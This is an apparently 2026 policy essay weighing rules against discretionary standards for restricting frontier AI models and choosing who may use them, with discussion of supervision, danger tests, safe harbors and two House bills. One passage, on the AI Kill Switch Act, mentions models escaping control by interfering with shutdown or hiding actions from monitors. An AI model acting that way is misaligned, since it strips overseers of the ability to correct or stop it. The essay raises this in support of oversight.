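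The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, academia and civil society, supports the first premise. It argues that many risks depend on the system around the model, who uses it and why, so safety is not a property of the model alone.

Suppose the five library maintainers apply for a model that finds flaws but cannot write exploits. The risk is fairly small even if one of them is careless with passwords. If the model can write working exploits, the same carelessness could let a thief attack the hospitals that use the library. If the team wants to test somebody else's library, the reviewer also has to ask whether the team has permission.

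If each of the four factors had ten levels that mattered, a rule covering every combination would need 10,000 entries, most of which would never come up. In practice, drafters pick a few facts that are easy to check, such as staff numbers, and hope that these track the danger.

Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) examines the complaint that rules are too crude for the variety of human affairs. Sunstein argues that the rule of law includes some attention to particulars and some law-making at the moment of decision, whereas Scalia had equated it with a law of rules. He defends a form of casuistry, or reasoning from case to case by comparison. A reviewer might ask whether the maintainers are more like the open-source team that the program admitted in May or the one it refused in July. Such comparisons constrain the reviewer's discretion, but only if somebody recorded the reasons for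 the earlier decisions.

Sunstein values rules partly because they let people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is, and he wants lawmakers to weigh both rules and standards in each setting.

Gillian Hadfield's *Weighing the Value of Vagueness* (1994) makes an economic case for leaving some laws vague. A precise law pushes everyone it covers toward the same conduct, which is wasteful if they differ in ways the lawmaker cannot see. For example, an access program that requires background checks on all staff might suit a bank but be impossible for a group of volunteers in five countries. If the program instead requires "reasonable care over who holds the login", each organization can take the precautions that make sense for it.

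Vague standards may also make applicants think harder. The philosopher Shiffrin (2010) argues that the opacity of standards is often a virtue because it prompts people to deliberate about what they ought to do. A firm that has to explain why its use of a model would be safe may notice a risk that it would have missed when filling in a tick-box form. But a dishonest applicant will put the same effort into a convincing story.

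### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Markus Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that it is hard to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer in seconds, but it can't take back exploits the customer has already written or a rival model the customer has trained on the model's answers. Theft of the model would be worse, because the thief could run it without safeguards.

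Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but a strict rule can be cautious too. Irreversibility favors standards only because it makes each mistake more harmful, which may justify a reviewer's extra hours. Discretion also allows smaller steps. A reviewer who is unsure about the five maintainers could admit one for a month, read the logs, and then decide about the others. But if an attacker finds the flaw in their library during that month, the delay can also cause irreversible harm.

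### Supervising the developers

The most developed proposal for discretion over AI companies is regulatory supervision. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI, takes the idea from banking. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before they reach the market. They also have wide discretion over how to respond to what they learn. A supervisor of AI developers might start with informal guidance, then require changes or delay a launch, and in extreme cases revoke a license. Supervisors could also discover powerful models that a company uses internally and has not announced.

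Wills gives three conditions for granting officials this much discretion in a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective
- the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion
- supervision could actually achieve it

He concludes that supervision of frontier developers is warranted. That conclusion is harder to apply to decisions about individual users. Fixed rules already handle identity and login security well, so those parts fail the first condition.

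The number of applicants is also a problem. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that close supervision is affordable only when there are few firms to supervise. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, at most 160 people in total. At the same rate, the three to six US companies that the essay counts at the AI frontier would need no more than 120 supervisors, while 5,000 security firms would need at least 75,000.

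Supervisors could influence who gets access without reading every application. The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank has good processes for managing its risks, and investigates particular questions in depth. An AI supervisor could likewise study how Anthropic and OpenAI choose users, and ask their reviewers to justify a sample of fifty refusals.

Even supervision needs a bright-line rule to settle which companies it covers. Wills suggests that a law could forbid developers from training a model with more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision.

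He also concedes that companies may not always know how to comply. But according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a firm that seeks advance approval from a cautious regulator benefits from greater legal uncertainty. Suppose access is worth $1 million to a firm, applying costs $5,000, and a precise rule would certainly exclude it. If a vague standard gives the firm a one-in-ten chance, applying is worth $95,000 on average, and the firm loses only the $5,000 if it is refused. A firm that was certain to qualify under the rule would be worse off under the standard. The public might be worse off too, if there was good reason to exclude the first firm.

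### Two tests of danger

A standard such as "restrict dangerous models" still leaves officials to decide what counts as dangerous. They could use either of Hoefer's two tests, judging a model by how much it adds to what adversaries can already do (incremental-risk) or only by whether it has the dangerous capability (capability-based).

The incremental-risk and capability-based tests can give opposite answers. Suppose the best hacking tool available to everyone completes 60 of 100 listed tasks, and developers then finish four models, one after another. The incremental-risk test restricts a model that completes at least 10 more tasks than the best tool available to everyone at the time. The capability-based test restricts any model that completes at least 70. In the table's incremental-risk results, each unrestricted model is assumed to become available to everyone before the next one arrives.

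| Model | Tasks completed | Best tool already available | Incremental-risk test | Capability-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 60 | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| B | 72 | 66 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| C | 78 | 72 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| D | 75 | 78 | Not restricted | Restricted |

Under the incremental-risk test, adversaries go from completing 60 tasks to completing 78 without officials restricting anything, because no single step is large enough to trigger a restriction. Officials could prevent this by always comparing new models with the original 60. But restricting models that beat 60 by 10 means restricting models that complete 70, which is in effect the capability-based test.

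The capability-based test has the opposite fault. It would restrict Model D even if adversaries could already use something better. The restriction would then deny them nothing, but D's developer would still lose its customers. Hoefer expects this test to cover many more models than the incremental-risk test, because nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could describe as sensitive. The incremental-risk test would keep restrictions fairly rare.

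The incremental-risk test is also harder to administer, because officials have to compare the model with every other tool and decide which adversary to consider. A model that would greatly expand what a small criminal gang could do may add nothing for an intelligence service with its own hackers.

The incremental-risk test requires much more judgment than the capability-based test, which can easily become a rule. Defenders of discretion therefore have the most reason to want the incremental-risk test. If officials find it too difficult and fall back on the capability-based test, they lose much of the reason for using a standard to decide coverage.

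When choosing users, reviewers could also consider how much risk each person's access would add. If a freely available model already finds most flaws in compression libraries, refusing the two foreign maintainers a slightly better one adds very little protection.

### Keeping the test secret

Some of the information in a test can be dangerous. Publishing a set of realistic attacks on a power grid would reveal which attacks the government thinks could work, and might help readers carry one out. It could also help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. If the eligibility conditions were public, a foreign intelligence service could set up a company that meets them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* similarly argues that companies can game reporting more easily when it is predictable. It proposes letting supervisors demand any information they consider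 relevant, which does not require secret criteria.

Security is a stronger reason to keep a test's tasks secret than to keep its threshold secret. Suppose developers can run the tasks themselves, and officials tell them only whether each version of a model is above the threshold. A developer that can adjust its model's score needs at most seven answers to find a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. If the tasks are secret, the developer doesn't know its model's score and learns much less from each answer. A government could therefore publish the threshold and the kinds of attack it tests for, but keep the tasks secret.

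None of this is an argument for discretion. Officials can have either secrecy or discretion without the other:

| | Officials must follow the result | Officials may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | Restrict any model that scores 70 on a public benchmark | Weigh a public list of factors |
| Secret test | Restrict any model that scores 70 on a classified benchmark | Weigh a classified list of factors |

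Discretion provides some of the same protection as secrecy, because an infiltrator who has read all the factors still cannot be sure how a reviewer will weigh them.

### Does the decision-maker know enough?

The argument for standards depends on a competent decision-maker, and governments may not have one. The Tony Blair Institute reported in September 2024 that many British regulators lacked resources, powers and technical AI expertise. The government had allocated £10 million to improve their capabilities, compared with £400 million for its AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. But the think tank opposed making the AI Safety Institute a regulator, because that would threaten the institute's position as a trusted technical body. The think tank's plan would have left the officials who understood the models best without the power to restrict them.

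In the United States, CAISI tests models before release and has examined what they can do with their safeguards removed. Hoefer therefore thinks the government can assess capabilities, but questions whether its agencies know enough about other tools around the world to judge what a new model adds.

The knowledge needed to judge users is spread across different organizations. A developer understands its model and safeguards, an intelligence agency may know something about hostile applicants, and a health regulator can tell whether a hospital's plans make sense. To weigh all four factors well, they would have to share what they know, which takes time and may involve classified or commercially sensitive information.

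A standard loses its main advantage if reviewers can't reliably tell cases apart. Kaplow points out that when adjudicators sort cases largely at random, the effect is much the same as if the law drew no distinctions. A security firm, for example, has little reason to improve its account security if the reviewer can't tell good security from bad.

Defenders of standards reply that governments can build this expertise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". It also urges governments to build regulatory capacity quickly and calls for independent third parties to test models and verify developers' claims. Wills expects supervisors to start by gathering information and spreading good safety practices between companies, and to intervene more forcefully if they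 later find serious risks. That order is sensible, but it means officials should acquire much of their expertise before they use their strongest powers, whereas decisions about Mythos came before anyone had much practice in choosing its users.

### When the decision-maker has something to gain

A competent decision-maker may also be biased. In *Discretion and Rules*, Schneider (1992) observed that discretion can reduce some of the drawbacks of rules, but weakens their advantages and creates a risk of abuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that officials who rely on industry experts may come to favor the industry (regulatory capture), and that the government may abuse its new powers.

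*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes two kinds of regulatory capture, neither of which requires a bribe. In material capture, officials are swayed by incentives such as the hope of a well-paid job at the company. In cultural capture, they come to share the values of the people they meet every day. The essay argues that supervision tends to make capture worse because supervisors have so much latitude and do much of their work in confidence.

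It quotes remedies from Wills. Agencies could rotate supervisors at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, examine the same issue at several companies, and appoint a devil's advocate. These measures could help with a supervisor who has become too friendly with Anthropic, but they would do much less about a president who wanted to punish Anthropic, because the next supervisor would work for the same president. Addressing that problem requires legal limits on officials.

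Defenders of standards can also argue that discretion may be better than a badly written rule, even when the decision-maker is biased. In *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, Gennaioli and Ponzetto (2015) modeled contracts with vague clauses that biased judges and opportunistic litigants could distort. They found that the best contract is vague even if the courts are very imperfect. But the parties to a contract choose its vague clauses together and an outside judge interprets them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each write and interpret their own access standards, and applicants have no say.

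Wills's conditions concern public servants, so they don't justify leaving this discretion with a company. Anthropic may be a good judge of whether five volunteers look after their passwords, but it is a much worse judge of an application from a rival AI developer's security team. It could refuse the application on the grounds that "the risk of misuse outweighs the defensive benefit", and nobody outside the company could tell whether that was the real reason.

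## The case for combining rules and standards

A rule could protect the rival developer without settling every application in advance. It might require Anthropic to admit any applicant that meets a published list of conditions and let it use its judgment on everyone else. The rival would only have to meet those conditions, and Anthropic could still consider a foreign hospital or a volunteer project that the drafters hadn't thought of.

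People who favor combining rules and standards think the arguments for each are right about part of the problem. They would use rules for what is easy to check, such as identity and account security, and judgment for what isn't, such as intent.

Combining rules and standards doesn't guarantee the advantages of both. A penetration-testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access has to collect the listed evidence, as under a rule, but still can't predict whether it will be approved, as under a standard. A useful combination has to settle what its rules guarantee and who must prove what in cases the rules don't decide, and five designs do this differently.

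| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for coverage, standard for eligibility | Which models to restrict | Who may use them |
| Rebuttable presumption | The usual outcome | Whether someone has proved that this case is unusual |
| Safe harbor | Conditions that guarantee access | Applicants who do not meet them |
| Standard that hardens into rules | At first, only the aim | Each type of case, until published decisions settle it |
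| Rules with an emergency power | What happens in normal times | Whether there is an emergency, and what to restrict |

### A rule for models and a standard for users

Suppose the government restricts any model that completes at least 70 of 100 published hacking tasks. A developer whose model completes 64 knows that it can sell the model to anyone. For restricted models, reviewers approve applicants when the defensive benefit of giving them access outweighs the risk of misuse.

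The coverage rule helps developers but not the five library maintainers, who would have to make the same case about benefit and risk as under a pure standard. An official who wanted to reward a friend could still do so when choosing users.

Executive Order 14409 has roughly this shape, but its classified threshold and undefined "trusted partners" give neither developers nor applicants much certainty.

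The opposite combination, a standard for coverage and a rule for eligibility, may be better. A rule saves the most work when there are many applicants, and experts could study the few new models one by one. But developers would no longer know in advance whether a model would be covered, which matters a great deal to a company with a finished model it can't sell.

### A presumption that someone can rebut

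The European Union's AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition. It can argue in the notice that its model nevertheless doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

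The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but these two procedures let officials correct its errors in both directions without investigating every model.

The presumption determines only which models are covered. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but these duties do not determine who may use a model.

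An access program could also apply a presumption to users, and its direction would matter a lot. Nobody can prove whether the five maintainers are honest. If the program presumes that small teams are unsafe, the five have to prove otherwise, and they will probably fail on intent even if their account security is excellent. If it presumes that maintainers of widely used libraries are safe, the five only have to show that they maintain one, and the company has to find evidence against them. If reviewers can find convincing evidence about intent for one applicant in ten, the presumption determines the outcome for the other nine.

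### A safe harbor

A safe harbor guarantees access to anyone who meets its conditions, and the company can't override it with other evidence. Applicants who miss a condition get an individual review instead of an automatic refusal.

Suppose the safe harbor covers teams that prove their identity, use security keys, and maintain a library that at least 10,000 other projects include. If 12,000 projects include the five maintainers' library, the maintainers only have to show that they meet those three conditions. If 9,000 projects include it, the maintainers have to persuade a reviewer that their library matters as much as a more popular one, perhaps because hospitals depend on it.

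This design suits a program where most applications are alike. In the earlier example, 45,000 of 50,000 applicants wanted to scan their own code. If a safe harbor for them costs $2 million to draft and saves $2,000 per application, it saves a net $88 million, as long as it doesn't cause costlier errors. The drafters don't have to write clauses for the 500 rare types of application that make up the rest.

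The main danger of guaranteeing access to every applicant who meets set conditions is that some may meet them all and still shouldn't have the model, such as a firm that an intelligence agency suspects of working for a foreign government. The pathogen law avoids this because officials must refuse anyone in its nine categories and can also refuse anyone else.

A company could also limit the risk by guaranteeing access only to its lowest tier. Anthropic could promise Defense Access to anyone who meets the conditions and keep judging applicants for Red Team Access. The safeguards on Defense Access would still block requests that only the higher tiers permit. Or Anthropic could turn its Red Team evidence list into a safe harbor. It would only need to replace the warning that matching a row doesn't guarantee approval with a promise that it does.

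### A standard that hardens into rules

A program can also start with judgment and become more rule-like with experience. Reviewers publish each decision with their reasons, later applicants rely on those decisions, and drafters eventually turn the settled points into conditions.

In the first month, the five maintainers would have to argue their whole case. A year later, they might find a decision in which reviewers admitted four volunteers who maintain an image library, and would only have to show that their own team is similar in the ways that mattered. If reviewers had instead refused the four because they shared one login, the five would know to set up separate logins before applying.

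Early applicants bear most of the burden of this learning. Published reasons can also help attackers, who could learn from a decision to admit a team that its library is full of old, unchecked code. Reviewers would have to leave out such details, which would make the decisions less useful to the next applicant.

*From Principles to Rules*, which Schuett and colleagues revised in August 2025, recommends a similar path for regulating AI developers, starting with broad principles. Regulators would closely oversee how developers follow them, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and could require a safety case before a launch. The requirements would probably become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. Some requirements, such as the kinds of information developers must report, could be specific from the start.

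The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly
- many safety practices are still new
- frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules
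- developers can cope with legal uncertainty

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might suit a field where adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can describe them, where people outside the companies can improve those measures about as well as the companies can, and where legal certainty is a major goal. They note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based. They also concede that the gap between developers' incentives and the public interest could favor either rules or principles, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule.

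The seven assumptions fit coverage decisions much better than eligibility decisions. Experts still disagree about what makes a model safe enough, and OpenAI can afford lawyers while they work it out. But banks and software companies have been checking identities and protecting logins for decades, and five volunteers can't easily cope with an uncertain application. The identity and login requirements in an eligibility test could therefore be rules from the start, by the reasoning of Schuett and colleagues. The test of intent may have to remain a standard for a long time.

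### Fixed rules with an emergency power that expires

The remaining design keeps fixed rules for normal times and gives officials a temporary power to depart from them. The Center for American Progress proposal for such a power suggested that Congress might be able to override a restriction. The proposal's limits on the power would apply regardless of which law officials used, so the government couldn't avoid them by using export controls. It described two U.S. House bills from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as early attempts to create such a power.

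| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systems developed with over $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them |
| Reason for an order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
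| Duration | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No expiry date |
| Review within the department | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Decision within 5 days of a petition; silence counts as refusal |
| Court review | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | Any order, within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency test is a standard with some numerical thresholds. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but would need a written finding, with facts and reasons, to replace it with a final one. Every order would have to state the conditions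 for lifting it.

The bill's ordinary provisions also combine rules and standards. Fixed thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending determine each developer's duties. The largest developers must hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether they have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

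The bill would not give the five maintainers a right to any model. In normal times they would apply to Anthropic for access, as they do now. In an emergency, the secretary could restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons" or for particular uses, so an order could cut off the two foreign maintainers or stop the whole team from writing exploits. Only the developer has a right to a hearing or to apply for the order to be lifted, so the five would have to persuade Anthropic to argue their case.

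Under these terms, the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have gone much as it did in June. It lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days a provisional order allows. Anthropic might still have been waiting for the result of its hearing when the ban ended, and no court could have reviewed the order in that time except on constitutional grounds. But Commerce would have had to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time. It would also have had to describe the danger and send the order to four congressional committees within three days.

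Anthropic's evidence about weaker models might also have helped the company. When the risk comes from a model's help with a cyberweapon, the bill counts only help "that is not publicly available", which is close to Hoefer's incremental-risk test. However, the bill's separate exclusion for public information doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign adversary will obtain the model. The clause would also do little about requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. It would make unauthorized actions unenforceable and let developers sue, but OpenAI complied with that request even though it was never enforceable.

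The AI Kill Switch Act covers a different kind of emergency, mostly incidents in which a model escapes control, for example by interfering with a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. It also covers unintended behavior that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so Amazon's test of Fable 5 would probably not have justified an order. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argued that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a good reason to require a shutdown capability, but it doesn't explain why an order should have no end date.

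LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill on July 23. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language about containing AI systems.

### An exact instruction for each applicant

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that easy prediction could make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state an aim, and software would work out what that aim requires in each situation and notify people before they act. A driver, for example, might see a speed limit calculated for the current road and weather. Casey and Niblett call such an instruction a micro-directive, which is as clear as a rule but fits the individual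 case as a standard would.

The five maintainers might receive an instruction allowing two of them to scan their library from two named computers until the end of March, but not to ask for working exploits. They wouldn't have to make any argument, but they would have to hand over whatever data the software needed.

Someone would first have to state the aim precisely enough for software to apply it, including how many honest teams the software may turn away to stop one attacker. The software would also need records of which past users turned out to be dangerous, and very few such records exist.

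Suppose 10 of 50,000 applicants are attackers, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest applicants. It would flag 9 attackers and about 500 honest applicants, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be dangerous. If each attacker would cause $1 billion of damage, refusing everyone flagged might still be worthwhile. But no developer could train such accurate software on ten known attackers, or test whether it worked on the next ten. Micro-directives are more realistic for permitted use, where classifiers already screen each request and developers can create as many test requests as they like.

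### When the exception swallows the rule

Every combination leaves room for judgment, and critics fear that officials will use that discretion so often that the rule hardly matters. Officials could treat every new model as an emergency. Large companies could pay lawyers to rebut every inconvenient presumption, and a company that dislikes its own safe harbor could make the conditions so strict that nearly everyone needs an individual review.

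American energy law shows how this can happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) describes a provision that gives the energy secretary temporary authority over the electricity system during emergencies. The Trump administration has used emergency orders to keep coal and gas plants open past their planned retirement. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open for 90 days, then renewed the order when it expired. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) found that such orders differed significantly from past practice, had a shaky legal basis, and threatened long-term changes to energy production.

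Final orders under the FRONTIER Act last 90 days and can be renewed without limit. A commerce secretary could keep a model restricted for a year with a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the secretary who wants the renewal also makes the finding. A court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

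Defenders of combinations reply that officials facing a real emergency will act whether or not the law provides for it. In June, the Commerce Department adapted export controls to a purpose they may not fit, and the White House simply asked OpenAI to hold back its model. A written exception at least has limits that a court or Congress can enforce. Lawmakers could also make it harder to abuse, for example by requiring a vote of Congress to extend any restriction beyond 135 days, the combined length of one provisional and one final order.

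This reply is convincing only if someone outside the agency can end the exception. An expiry date achieves little if the same official can renew the order indefinitely. For safe harbors and presumptions, an outside body could check how often the exception decides the outcome. The conditions would be working if 2% of successful applicants needed an individual review, but if 60% did, the program would in practice be a standard, and its drafters should rewrite the conditions.

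The rule can also discourage reviewers from making exceptions. If the five maintainers' library appears in 9,000 projects instead of 10,000, they are entitled to an individual review, but the reviewer has a strong reason to refuse them. Nobody will blame a reviewer for turning away a team that missed a published condition, but a reviewer who admits the team is responsible if one of them sells the login. A program that wants reviewers to use their judgment therefore has to protect them when a reasonable admission goes wrong.

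## Whether applicants can predict the decision

If 9,000 projects include the five maintainers' library, the maintainers know that a rule requiring 10,000 excludes them. They can't tell whether a reviewer with discretion would admit them anyway, or whether applying is worth several evenings of unpaid work. Defenders of rules consider this uncertainty one of the main drawbacks of standards and think only a rule can remove it. Defenders of standards reply that people cope with uncertain decisions all the time, and that officials can reduce the uncertainty by explaining their decisions or giving early advice.

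### Too much caution or too little

Uncertainty about the law can make people too careful or not careful enough, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). An earlier working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics. One of its examples is a railroad whose sparks might set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters.

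Suppose the railroad must pay for the fires if a court later decides that it took more risk than the law allows. If the railroad knows the limit, and the limit is the best one for society, it will stay exactly at the limit. If it doesn't know the limit, it might escape payment even if it is careless, which makes precautions less worthwhile. But each extra precaution also lowers its chance of having to pay at all, and that can be worth more to the railroad than the damage the precaution prevents.

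At the level of risk that is best for society, the railroad has a reason to take more risk if

**(1 − *F*) × *L′* > *F′* × *L***

and a reason to take less if the inequality points the other way. *L* is the expected damage and *F* is the chance that the court holds the railroad liable. *L′* and *F′* are how fast each of them rises as the railroad takes more risk. The left side is the extra damage the railroad expects to get away with, and the right side is the cost of being more likely to pay for everything.

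These effects need not cancel out, even if the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. The railroad tends to be too careful if even its best behavior leaves a lot of expected damage, because any finding against it is expensive. Fear of risk makes it more careful still. But if the court charges only for the damage above the legal limit, the railroad is never too careful, because it pays almost nothing for a slight violation.

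When an AI model must pass a review before launch, a developer whose safeguards fall slightly short may lose as many weeks of sales as one whose safeguards fall far short.

Suppose a developer can choose among five levels of safeguards, and failing a review would delay its launch at a cost of $150 million. Stricter safeguards prevent more misuse but also block more harmless requests, which costs the developer customers. The table compares two reviews, using invented numbers:

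- In the slightly unclear review, the developer sees a 60% chance that officials will require level 3, a 20% chance of level 2 and a 20% chance of level 4.
- In the very unclear review, it sees a 25% chance that officials will approve anything and a 25% chance that they will refuse everything. Otherwise they are equally likely to require any of the five levels.

| Safeguards | Cost to developer | Expected harm to others | Developer's cost with expected delay, slightly unclear review | Developer's cost with expected delay, very unclear review |
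|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $5 million | $100 million | $155 million | $102.5 million |
| Level 2 | $15 million | $60 million | $135 million | **$97.5 million** |
| Level 3 | $35 million | $30 million | $65 million | $102.5 million |
| Level 4 | $60 million | $15 million | **$60 million** | $112.5 million |
| Level 5 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million | $137.5 million |

Level 3 is best for everyone combined, because the total cost of the safeguards and the remaining harm is lowest there, at $65 million. If officials announced that they required level 3, the developer would choose it. In the slightly unclear review, the developer chooses level 4 to be safe and blocks more harmless requests than it should. In the very unclear review, it chooses level 2, because better safeguards barely improve its chances of approval. A developer that expected a refusal whatever it did would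 choose level 1.

The developer pays $35 million under the clear requirement, $60 million under the slightly unclear one and $97.5 million under the very unclear one. It would therefore prefer a clear requirement for level 4, which is stricter than necessary, to the very unclear one. Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that sophisticated corporations do lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

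Officials could also correct the developer's choice by changing the delay that follows a failed review, without making the test clearer. In the slightly unclear review, the developer would choose level 3 if failure cost it between about $38 million and $125 million, so a shorter delay would be enough. In the very unclear review, the delay would have to cost it between $200 million and $250 million. To set the right delay, officials would need to know how uncertain the developer was, and it would probably be easier to tell the developer what they wanted.

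A security firm seeking access to a restricted model could reasonably want a vague test for admission and a precise list of permitted uses. A vague admission test may give the firm a chance that a precise rule would deny. Once it has access, vague limits on use make it worse off if the company that supplied the model pursues mainly serious violations. A strict reading of "legitimate defensive work" can turn a small misstep into a serious violation, while a generous reading gives nothing extra to a firm that was already complying.

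### Fair notice in US law

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 2012, the U.S. Supreme Court described two purposes for this rule. People should know what the law requires so that they can act accordingly, and officials need enough guidance that they don't enforce it arbitrarily.

The Court had applied the doctrine to a city's noise ordinance in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which arose from a conviction after a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. The Court thought vague laws can trap innocent people, invite discriminatory enforcement and discourage free speech, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Grayned v. City of Rockford*. A dissent in a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court case repeats the warning from *Grayned* that uncertainty makes people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The developer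 that chooses level 4 safeguards is responding to uncertainty in the same way.

But the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the noise ordinance, although it set no limit in decibels. The ordinance banned only noise that a person made willfully and that disrupted school activities. Police officers still had to use some judgment, which the Court accepted because the ordinance limited that judgment and the city council had made the basic policy choices. Fair notice therefore doesn't require a bright-line rule. A standard for AI access might meet the same test if it named the harm officials were trying to prevent and required evidence that an applicant could cause it. A standard such as "restrict models that pose a national security risk" gives officials much more discretion than the noise ordinance gave the police.

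In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for Fox and ABC because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters, had not given them fair notice of a sudden change in policy. The FCC had emphasized repeated swearing in its enforcement. It then decided that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could be an offense, and applied this to programs the networks had already broadcast.

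The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decision even though the agency had declined to fine Fox and had promised not to count the broadcasts against it when renewing licenses. According to Justia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), the FCC could still legally consider past offenses when setting a penalty, and due process does not leave companies "at the mercy of noblesse oblige", meaning the goodwill of the powerful. The FCC's finding could also hurt a broadcaster's reputation, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*.

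AI developers also depended on officials' goodwill in 2026, but it is not clear that *Fox* would have helped them. The Commerce Department's June 12 directive required a license from then on, and did not penalize Anthropic for having released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The requirement itself was clear. Anthropic might have had a stronger argument that the enforcement was arbitrary, since officials had not published a test that would account for their choice of these two models.

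The doctrine is even harder to apply to the White House's voluntary framework. Courts use it to strike down laws and regulations that carry penalties, and a company that declines a voluntary review has broken no law. The executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such reviews mandatory, as a May 2026 Lawfare podcast discussed. Officials can instead use informal pressure, which a court cannot easily strike down when nobody has written it down. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of making a poor relationship worse.

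A developer could argue that the label "covered frontier model" harms its reputation and might count against it later, as the FCC's finding against Fox could have. But a statute let the FCC use its findings to set penalties, while the executive order attaches no penalty to the label. Applicants that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away have an even weaker case, because due process limits the government, not private companies acting on their own.

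### What developers could predict in 2026

On June 26, the day OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 began, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed." By his account, the Trump administration, which he had advised on AI, didn't know either. Without a safety standard, officials could not tell when a powerful model was safe enough, so Ball expected them to refuse every request for a general release.

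Ball also doubted that a good standard would come soon. Officials had hired a new head of CAISI, the government's AI testing office, who had experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired that person within days. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared. Ball thought that even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Ball disclosed in the essay an upcoming job at OpenAI, which had a model waiting for release, but supported government action on catastrophic risks.

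The prediction that officials would always refuse was too pessimistic. They lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9. The White House did not finish its framework until August. These releases don't refute Ball's main complaint, however. OpenAI and Anthropic got their models released by talking to officials and making changes until the officials were satisfied, and other developers could not have read what the two companies had to do.

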